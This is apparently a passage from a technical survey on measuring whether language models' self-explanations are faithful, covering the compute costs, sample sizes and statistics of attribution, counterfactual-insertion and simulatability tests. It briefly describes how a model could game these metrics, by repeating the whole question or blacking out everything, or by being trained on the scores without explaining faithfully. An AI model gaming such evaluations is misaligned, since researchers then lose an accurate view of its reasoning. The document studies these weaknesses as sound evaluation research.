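A deletion curve needs one pass for the full prompt, which all the methods share, and one for each cut-off. With $k$ cut-offs, two directions of removal and $M$ attribution methods, each example takes $2kM + 1$ passes. The table applies this formula to ten methods and 1,000 questions of 60 tokens each. The model has 8 billion parameters and processes 200 tokens per pass, at 200 trillion operations per second. The soft test draws three random samples at each of 19 values of $\pi$ for each of its two measures, as in *Grad-ELLM*.

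| Test | Passes per method | Passes per question, ten methods | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cut-offs, both directions | 10 | 101 | 27 minutes |
| Corrected soft test | 114 | 1,142 | 5.1 hours |
| Every cut-off, both directions | 120 | 1,201 | 5.3 hours |
| The same with normalisation, beam of 5 | 120 | 19,201 | 85 hours |

These figures exclude the compute needed to produce the attributions. AttnLRP takes the equivalent of three passes, so the soft test uses 38 times as much compute as the attribution it checks. For LIME with 500 masks, the test uses less than a quarter as much compute as the attribution. Normalisation adds 18,000 passes per question however many methods the researcher compares, so it makes sense to run it on a sample of questions. Normalisation for 100 questions would take about eight hours.

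A researcher can check a method on 1,000 questions and then apply it to 20,000, so a study with more questions doesn't need a larger evaluation. But the result may not hold for another model or task, so each new combination of model and task needs its own evaluation. For eleven models on five tasks, as in the CC-SHAP study, testing every cut-off would take about 290 GPU hours, while testing five cut-offs would take about 25.

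## Testing 75 models without attribution

Checking an attribution method again for every model and task takes a lot of computation when a study covers many models. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models without using attribution. They inserted one word at a time into a question and, if the word changed the model's answer, checked whether the explanation mentioned it. They believe this is the widest coverage of any faithfulness study so far.

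### One inserted word

Suppose someone adds "greasy" to the hamburger question, so that it begins "While eating a greasy hamburger with friends", and the model's answer changes from "have fun" to "indigestion". The new word affected the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The model receives the altered question in a fresh session, with no indication that another version exists.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* introduced this check, the counterfactual test, for small T5 models. It compared inserting random words with inserting words chosen by a helper model trained to change the answer. For up to 46 per cent of examples, the helper found a word that changed the answer but didn't appear in the explanation. Combining the helper's insertions with the random ones raised the maximum to 59 per cent. The percentage grows with the number of words tried, so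 results aren't comparable between studies that tried different numbers of words.

Surprising words can change a model's answer. Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model assigned a probability of 99.8 per cent to the answer that the sentence left the question open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model assigned 93.8 per cent to the answer that the man was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

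A model's score on the counterfactual test is the share of answer-changing words that its explanations mention. A model can therefore get full marks by repeating the whole question as its explanation, even if it picks its answers at random. One test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* has a similar loophole. It asks a model to black out the important words, and the model passes if it can no longer answer. A model could pass by blacking out everything, although none in that study did.

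Siegel and Heess (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, closed the loophole in the counterfactual test by also counting the insertions that made little difference. Their correlational version measures how far each insertion moves the model's probabilities for the possible answers $c$:

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - p'_c|$$

For "greyish", $I$ is 0.94. The score is the correlation between $I$ and a second number, which is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. A model scores above zero only if it mentions influential words more often than others. If its explanations repeat every question in full, the second number is always 1 and the correlation is undefined.

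### Two measures from one table

Siegel and colleagues simplified this test into the phi-CCT, which asks only whether the model's preferred answer changed. Here are invented results for 1,000 insertions:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | $a = 40$ | $b = 60$ |
| Answer unchanged | $c = 90$ | $d = 810$ |

The phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes-or-no results:

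$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{32{,}400 - 5{,}400}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 130 \times 870}} = 0.27$$

Their other measure, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a classifier that picks out the influential words. Its true positive rate is $a/(a+b)$, here 0.40, and its false positive rate is $c/(c+d)$, here 0.10. The researcher asks the model for explanations of different lengths and plots each pair of rates as a point, with the false positive rate $x$ on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate $y$ on the vertical. F-AUROC is the area under the outer edge of these points, including the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1):

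$$\text{F-AUROC} = \sum_i (x_{i+1} - x_i)\,\frac{y_i + y_{i+1}}{2}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the explanations don't distinguish influential words from others, and 1 means that they distinguish them perfectly. Suppose the table above describes a model's concise explanations, and the same model also writes longer ones that mention more words of both kinds.

| Explanations | Mentioned, answer changed | Mentioned, answer unchanged | Original test | phi-CCT | Area, this point only |
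|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Comprehensive | 80 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Whole question repeated | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 1.00 | none | 0.50 |

The original test favours the longer explanations, while the phi-CCT favours the concise ones. F-AUROC combines the concise and comprehensive points into one score, which is 0.71 for the model.

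The phi-CCT also depends on how often insertions change the answer. If only 14 of the 1,000 insertions had changed it, with the same two rates as for the concise explanations, the phi-CCT would fall from 0.27 to 0.12, while F-AUROC would stay the same. The example is realistic, because only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on ComVE.

### What 53 million insertions cost

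The 75 models are 34 open pretrained models, an instruction-tuned version of each, and seven closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The open models range from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Siegel and colleagues tested them on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, with 20,000 insertions for each dataset. They inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, then used a Qwen model to rate how natural the results were and kept the top 5 per cent. They also switched off random sampling, so an answer could change only because of the inserted word.

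The study tested each instruction-tuned model with 20 prompt settings, combining two orders (explanation before or after the answer), the presence or absence of human-written explanations as examples, and five instructions about length. Pretrained models can't follow instructions reliably, so the study varied only the order for them. Across the three datasets, there were 2,664 combinations and about 53 million insertions.

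Each insertion requires one new response. All insertions into a question share the response to the original question, so the number of runs per question depends on the size of the dataset. The table compares this with attributing one answer and one explanation for a 60-token question.

| Method | Runs per question |
|---|---|
| Insertions, e-SNLI | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 6 |
| Insertions, ECQA | 10 |
| Insertions, ComVE | 21 |
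| SHAP, 121 subsets | 242 |
| LIME, 500 masks | 1,000 |

The study as a whole still required a lot of computing. Siegel and colleagues report about 40 GPU hours per combination and 80,000 for all the open models, which is roughly 200 times the estimate for running LIME on the entire Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. Testing the seven closed models took another 7 billion input tokens and 700 million output tokens.

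Forty GPU hours for 20,000 insertions is about 7 seconds each. Judging by the closed models, each insertion involved reading about 830 tokens and writing about 80. Most of the tokens read were the ten solved examples in each prompt. An open model of average size, 19 billion parameters, should need about 0.2 seconds for this on a GPU running at 200 trillion operations per second. Much of the difference probably comes from writing the text token by token, which leaves most of a GPU's capacity idle.

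At the same ideal rate, attributing every original answer and explanation from the open models would take about 400,000 GPU hours with LIME but only about 2,400 with AttnLRP. Compute alone therefore didn't rule out attribution on this scale. But AttnLRP would have needed working code for every architecture and couldn't have covered the closed models.

### Larger models score as more faithful

The phi-CCT explained 92 per cent of the variance in the version that uses probabilities, while the original counterfactual test explained only 9 per cent. The probabilities add so little because most insertions hardly change them, and partial shifts are rare. Parcalabescu and Frank had welcomed the use of probabilities because it avoids comparing the meaning of two outputs, but for average scores the answers alone are nearly as informative.

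Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the measures also rose with accuracy on the three tasks, and F-AUROC correlated with it most strongly. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. Instruction-tuned models did better on ECQA and pretrained models on e-SNLI, largely because the pretrained models copied the length of the human-written examples.

The evidence for the size trend is less varied than one might expect from 75 models, because the 13 families come from seven developers and 38 of the models are versions of Qwen. The trend also appears in the other families, but several of those have only two or three sizes.

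It is harder to tell whether larger models are better at reporting what influenced them. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons probably match the reasons a person would give, so a model could score well just by writing a plausible explanation. The insertions may add to this effect. If a large model changes its answer mainly when an inserted word changes the meaning of the question, any sensible explanation is likely to mention that word. A small model that changes its answer because of "greyish" has to mention a word that nobody would expect to matter. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing models on questions with several plausible routes to the answer, using insertions that affect only some of those routes.

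### Why the eleven-model study found no trend

The simplest reason why Parcalabescu and Frank found no size trend is that they tested a limited range of model sizes. Apart from GPT-2, their models had between 7 and 40 billion parameters, and they tested only LLaMA 2 and Falcon in more than one size, with two sizes each. Siegel and colleagues tested eight sizes of Qwen 1.5 alone, from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters.

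The sample was also much smaller, with 100 examples per task, so noise could easily have hidden a modest trend. Siegel and colleagues needed a large sample because insertions rarely change the answer. At the ComVE rate of 1.4 per cent, 100 insertions would change one or two answers, and even 20,000 change only about 280.

The measures also differ. CC-SHAP compares the influence of all the question's words on the answer and on the explanation, whereas the phi-CCT checks whether the explanation contains one particular word. A larger model might become better at naming influential words without relying on the question's words in the same proportions for its answer and its explanation. The range and the sample are enough to explain the missing trend, but they don't show that CC-SHAP would find a trend in a larger study.

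Running CC-SHAP on the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 would help separate these explanations. With 100 examples from each of five tasks, it would take about ten days at the original four minutes per example, or less than six GPU hours at the ideal rate.

### What one word leaves out

The counterfactual test of "greasy" provides no information about "friends", "hamburger" or any other word that was already in the question. An explanation can pass the test by mentioning "greasy" and still misrepresent everything else that led to the answer. Attribution would at least give those words rough scores.

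Siegel and colleagues inserted only adjectives and adverbs, so they didn't test nouns, verbs or negations. Like leave-one-out, their test misses redundant reasons, because adding a second sufficient reason to a question doesn't change the model's prediction. On ComVE, an insertion can make both sentences go against common sense, or neither.

Siegel and colleagues also used a narrow test for mentions. The explanation had to contain the inserted word or another form of it, such as "greasiness". An explanation that blames the "oily" hamburger doesn't count, but one that contains the word "greasy" could count even if it calls the grease irrelevant. They tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

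Even a changed answer doesn't prove that the model based its new answer on the inserted word. Parcalabescu and Frank note that an insertion may shift the model's focus to another part of the input. If "greasy" made the model pay more attention to "hamburger", an explanation that mentioned only the hamburger could be faithful and still fail the test.

Siegel and colleagues also warn against using the scores as a training target. A model could learn to score well without faithfully explaining its answer, either by reporting only the adjectives and adverbs that influenced it or by listing words without describing their role.

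### Predicting the model's next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Siegel also worked on, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural questions. They instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a similar, real question. For example, a model may predict heart disease for one patient and not for another who differs only in age. If the model explained its first answer by citing the patient's age, that explanation should help an observer predict the second.

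The observers are five other language models. Each sees the first question, the answer and the second question, and predicts the second answer once with the explanation and once without it. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

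For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent. That is about 10 of a possible 29 percentage points, or an NSG of 35.6 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, the questions in a pair differ in at most two features. All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Larger models didn't always have a higher NSG.

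| Family, smallest or lightest model first | NSG, per cent |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3: 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
| GPT-5: nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3: Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

A model with 4 billion parameters scored best. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size matters little once a model is modestly capable. This fits the Gemma models better than the Qwen models, which kept improving up to 32 billion parameters. Together, the studies support the claim that explanations improve with size among small models, but the evidence for larger models depends on the model family and the measure.

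The averages also hide large failures. For 6 to 15 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women in the dilemma swapped places, it intervened. Across the moral dilemmas, some models had a negative NSG, meaning their explanations made the observers' predictions worse.

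Any sensible explanation might produce a positive NSG, even if the model has no access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the three best models in each family, NSG was 30 to 36 per cent with a model's own explanations and 28 to 33 per cent with the substitutes. The difference, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, was statistically significant in every family, and they take it as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes, which were written without access to the original model's reasons, provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

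Explanations help partly because, without them, the observers too often predicted that the second answer would differ from the first. When the tested model had given the same answer twice, one observer, Qwen3-32B, wrongly predicted a change in 39 per cent of cases without the explanation and 20 per cent with it.

Mayne and colleagues' test needs at most 12 runs per pair, two of the tested model and ten of the observers. These runs need only text input and output, so the test works on closed models, as do the phi-CCT and F-AUROC. LIME and SHAP also need output probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Even with those probabilities, running LIME with 500 masks on every original answer and explanation in the 75-model study would take about 180 billion input tokens per closed model, compared with the roughly 1 billion Siegel and colleagues used.

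## How cost has limited the models and datasets studied

Text-only tests have covered up to 75 models, including closed ones, but none of the attribution studies in the table below covers more than 11. The pass counts for ContextCite and AttriBoT are for the 800-token bridge article, and the rest are for a 60-token question. A backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Study | Models | Datasets | Examples per dataset | Passes per attribution | Access needed | Property measured |
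|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank | 11 | 5 | 100 | 121 | output probabilities | self-consistency |
| Self-Consistency Bank, Admoni and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 2,590 to 10,882 | 500 (LIME) or 75 (integrated gradients) | output probabilities (LIME) or weights | self-consistency |
| AttnLRP | 3 | 3 | 4,000 in the deletion test | 3 | weights | effect of deleting tokens |
| ContextCite | 2 | 3 | up to 1,000 | 32 | output probabilities | effect of deleting sentences |
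| AttriBoT | 2 | 3 | about 1,000 | 20 | output probabilities | agreement with leave-one-out |
| AT2 | 3 | 6 | 400 | 0.5, after training | weights | effect of hiding text |
| Noiser | 6 | 3 | 140 to 875 on two tasks | 1,200 to 6,600 | weights | effect of erasing parts of embeddings |
| phi-CCT and F-AUROC | 75 | 3 | 20,000 insertions | none | text | whether explanations mention influential words |
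| Simulatability gain | 18 | 7 | about 1,000 pairs | none | text | whether explanations help predict answers |

The number of passes a method needs is a poor predictor of how much an attribution study covers. AttnLRP needs three passes per attribution, and its developers tested it on three language models, while the CC-SHAP study covered 11 models at 121 passes per attribution. The studies of CC-SHAP, ContextCite, AttriBoT and AT2 each cover roughly 4,000 to 6,000 pairs of model and question, although their methods need anywhere from half a pass to 121 passes. One reason is that developers of a method that needs few passes still have to run many ablations to check its scores. Another is that a few models are usually enough to show that a new method works.

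The number of datasets varies even less, from three to seven, and this holds for the text-only tests too. Each new dataset needs its own prompts and a way to read off the model's answer, which take people's time rather than GPU time to prepare. Admoni and colleagues say they chose multiple-choice questions because these provide a well-defined answer to attribute, and that open-ended tasks would make both the attribution and its evaluation considerably more complex.

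### What researchers left out

Some researchers say that computing cost decided which models they tested. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) compared attributions for prompted and fine-tuned models when training data is scarce. It used BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which are far smaller than current chat models. The study covered 144 combinations of three models, four ways of adapting them, six training-set sizes and two datasets, and the researchers considered it infeasible to run large language models in so many combinations.

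They tested one large model, Vicuna, on 100 examples per dataset, always with eight solved examples in the prompt. Shapley values scored better than integrated gradients and attention weights, as in their main experiments, so they suggest that their findings carry over to large models. The evidence for this is weak. On e-SNLI, the faithfulness scores (lower is better) were 0.00 for Shapley values, 0.02 for attention and 0.05 for integrated gradients. With 100 examples, differences that small could be due to chance. For the RoBERTa model in the same comparison, integrated gradients did slightly better than Shapley values on both datasets.

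Admoni and colleagues checked a second model family, Qwen, on only one dataset because of the computation required. That dataset, ECQA, supplies half of the bank's questions. Running LIME on the other half would have taken about 123 more GPU hours at the ideal rate used for the bank, or 176 at the rate of one minute per question reported in an early version of their paper. That is five to seven days on one GPU, which is a lot for an appendix but little compared with the 80,000 GPU hours of the 75-model study.

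AttnLRP also left SHAP out of its language tests because it required too much compute, and AttriBoT left out the longest documents for the same reason. As a result, it is hardest to tell how much accuracy a low-compute method loses on large models and long inputs, where researchers most need such methods.

### Compressed models

Quantization saves memory by storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits. A 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but only 36 at 4 bits, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. However, a researcher who quantizes a larger model to make it fit is studying a slightly different model from the original. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether quantization changes self-explanations.

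Wang and colleagues compared six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with four or five quantized versions of each, 34 settings in total. They applied CC-SHAP, the counterfactual test and the biasing-features test to e-SNLI and to HealthFC, a set of health questions with accompanying documents. On average, quantization lowered the results by 1.6 per cent on the counterfactual test, 3.8 per cent on biasing features and 0.04 on CC-SHAP. They consider these losses modest.

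The average combines very different results for Qwen and Llama. CC-SHAP rose by an average of 0.003 across the 40 Qwen comparisons but fell by an average of 0.11 across the 16 Llama comparisons. The largest drop was on e-SNLI, where a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.28, compared with 0.74 for the original. A study of Qwen alone would have found no effect on CC-SHAP, no matter how many examples it used, so including a second model family was more useful here than a larger sample.

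CC-SHAP did not rise consistently with model size in these results, which cover a wider range of sizes than the original CC-SHAP study. Among the unquantized Qwen models, it rose steadily with size from 0.77 to 0.83 on HealthFC, but on e-SNLI the smallest model scored higher than the two middle-sized ones. The larger Llama scored lower on HealthFC than the smaller one, at 0.41 compared with 0.75.

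Wang and colleagues don't state how many examples they scored with CC-SHAP. Their pass rates for the other two tests suggest 500 examples for e-SNLI, where the rates are multiples of 0.2 per cent, and 350 for HealthFC, where the rates fit a sample of that size. Scoring the same examples with CC-SHAP in all 34 settings would have taken 80 days at the original four minutes per example. They must have had a faster set-up, used several machines or scored fewer examples.

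The missing details make it hard to tell why the scores are so high. Most lie between 0.5 and 0.9, whereas no average in the original study exceeded 0.35. Newer models may be more self-consistent, but such a large difference could also come from changes in the prompts or the code.

### What a small sample can show

If a share $p$ of $n$ independent examples passes a test, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

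$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a pass rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is ±9.8 percentage points with 100 examples, ±4.4 with 500 and ±0.7 with 20,000. If two models each answer a different set of 100 questions, the margin for the difference between their pass rates is ±14 points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows this margin, because some of the variation between questions cancels out.

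Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. At four minutes each, 20,000 examples would take 56 days for a single model and dataset.

The ±0.7 also assumes that every example is independent, which isn't true when several come from the same question. The 75-model study made about 20 insertions into each ComVE question. If results from the same question have a correlation of $\rho$ and each question supplies $k$ of them, the effective sample size is

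$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation were only 0.1, the 20,000 insertions would provide as much information as 6,900 independent ones, and the margin of error would be ±1.2 points. New questions therefore add more information than further insertions into the old ones.

Small samples can still reveal a pattern that recurs across models and tasks. In Parcalabescu and Frank's study, chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral scored higher than base versions in 28 of 30 comparisons. Many of those comparisons would be inconclusive alone, but nearly all of them would rarely agree by chance. However, they come from only three pairs of models, so they are weak evidence about other model families.

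### Dividing a fixed budget

A researcher with a fixed budget must choose between more examples and more ablations for each one. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true scores between examples, and let $\sigma_a^2/m$ be the variance of the error in one example's score after $m$ ablations. The variance of the average over $n$ examples, and the total cost, are

$$V = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_a^2/m}{n} \qquad C = n(c_0 + c_1 m)$$

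Here $c_0$ is the fixed cost of an example, such as having the model write its answer and explanation, and $c_1$ is the cost of one ablation. Replacing $n$ with $C/(c_0 + c_1 m)$ gives

$$V = \frac{1}{C}\Bigl[\sigma_b^2 c_0 + \sigma_a^2 c_1 + \sigma_b^2 c_1 m + \frac{\sigma_a^2 c_0}{m}\Bigr]$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with $m$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

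$$m^* = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}}$$

This result doesn't depend on the budget $C$, so a researcher who gets more computing time should use it for more examples and keep the number of ablations the same.

Suppose writing an answer and explanation takes 2 seconds and one ablation of both takes 0.02 seconds. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.2 and $\sigma_a$ is 2, the best number of ablations is $10 \times \sqrt{100} = 100$. One GPU hour then buys the following:

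| Ablations per example | Examples | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,636 | 0.016 |
| 32 | 1,364 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 300 | 0.013 |
| 2,000 | 86 | 0.022 |

The exact number of ablations matters little near the best value. Using 500 ablations instead of 100 raises the standard error by about a third with the same computing time, and matching the precision of 100 ablations would take 1.8 hours. Researchers can estimate $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ by scoring a few dozen examples twice in a pilot study, with new masks the second time.

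If the answers and explanations already exist, $c_0$ is close to zero, and the formula gives the smallest number of ablations the method can work with. That number would be a poor choice for a study of self-consistency.

### Noise makes models look inconsistent

The budget formula assumes that errors cancel out over many examples, but they don't in a study of self-consistency, because random errors in either set of scores make the answer and the explanation look less alike in every example.

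The size of the effect depends on the reliability of each set of scores, which is the share of the variance between tokens that reflects real differences rather than noise. If the answer's scores have reliability $R_A$, the explanation's have reliability $R_E$, and their errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_E}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and 500 masks give both sets a reliability of 0.8. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of masks, which gives these results:

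| Masks | Reliability | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A researcher who used 100 masks on thousands of examples would report a correlation of 0.27, less than half the true value, with a narrow margin of error. The noise can also create differences between models. If two models both have a true correlation of 0.6 but reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, they will score 0.48 and 0.30. Longer prompts could have the same effect, because the researcher has to estimate more scores from the same number of masks.

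Sampling noise from LIME's random masks could explain part of the gap in the Self-Consistency Bank, where the larger model's mean correlation on ECQA was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients, which use no random masks. For noise alone to produce the gap, LIME's reliability would have to be about 0.43. Nobody has reported its actual reliability, and the two methods may also differ for other reasons.

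Researchers who saved the results for each mask could estimate the reliability without running the model again. They would split the 500 masks into two halves, compute LIME scores from each half and correlate the two sets. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability with all 500 masks is about

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

In the example, the two halves would correlate at 0.67, so the reliability would be 0.80. Dividing the measured 0.48 by 0.80 recovers the true 0.6.

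The correction holds for ordinary correlations but only approximately for rank correlations and cosines. It also magnifies the remaining error, so it can't make scores that are mostly noise reliable. If the researcher uses the same masks for the answer and the explanation, the errors in the two may be related, which could raise the measured correlation instead of lowering it. Splitting the masks can't detect an error that both halves share, such as one caused by a model's unusual output when it is given padding tokens.

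A study of self-consistency should first choose enough masks to give reliable results, then use the remaining compute for more examples. A comparison within one model and method, such as between correct and incorrect answers, can tolerate more noise if the noise is about the same in both groups.

### What free computing would change

If computing were free, researchers could use as many masks as they needed, so sampling noise would no longer be a problem for open models. They could also run every test on every open model. They would rarely need architecture-specific code, because ablation works on any model they can run.

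Some practical limits would remain, such as the availability of quantized models. Wang and colleagues chose their six models because quantized versions were already available, but they had no 8-bit GPTQ version (one of their quantization methods) of either Llama model. Someone has to make such versions and check that they work.

Gradients, relevance propagation and attention weights would still be unusable on closed models, because they require access to the model's internal values. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that CC-SHAP isn't limited to open models but does need probabilities. It needs the probability of an existing text after each change to the prompt, which a service doesn't provide if it reports probabilities only for newly generated tokens.

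When a service doesn't provide the probability of a short answer, a researcher can estimate it by asking the same question many times. With a hundred responses, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 would be accurate to within about 0.1. Doing this for all 121 subsets of a 60-token question takes 12,100 calls, compared with 121 when the service provides the probability.

Researchers can't practically estimate an explanation's probability by counting how often the model writes it. If an explanation has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the model would write exactly that explanation about once in 5 billion attempts. A researcher could instead change the input and measure how similar in meaning the new explanations are to the original, as MExGen does, but the attribution would then depend on the similarity measure as well as on the model. Companies could solve this problem with little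 computation by returning the probability of any text that a researcher submits.

If computing were free, long outputs would be easier to study because a researcher could have the model rewrite its reasoning after every ablation. The researcher would still have to decide whether to attribute the answer to the question alone or also to the reasoning, since these attributions measure different things.

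Larger studies would still lack an agreed measure of faithfulness. When Wang and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with its 4-bit GPTQ version on e-SNLI, the pass rate on the biasing-features test fell from 90 to 42 per cent, while CC-SHAP rose from 0.82 to 0.90. The pass rates suggest that the explanations became far less faithful, while the CC-SHAP scores suggest that they became slightly more self-consistent. The fall in the pass rate is much too large to be sampling error with 500 examples, so a larger sample wouldn't settle which result to rely on.
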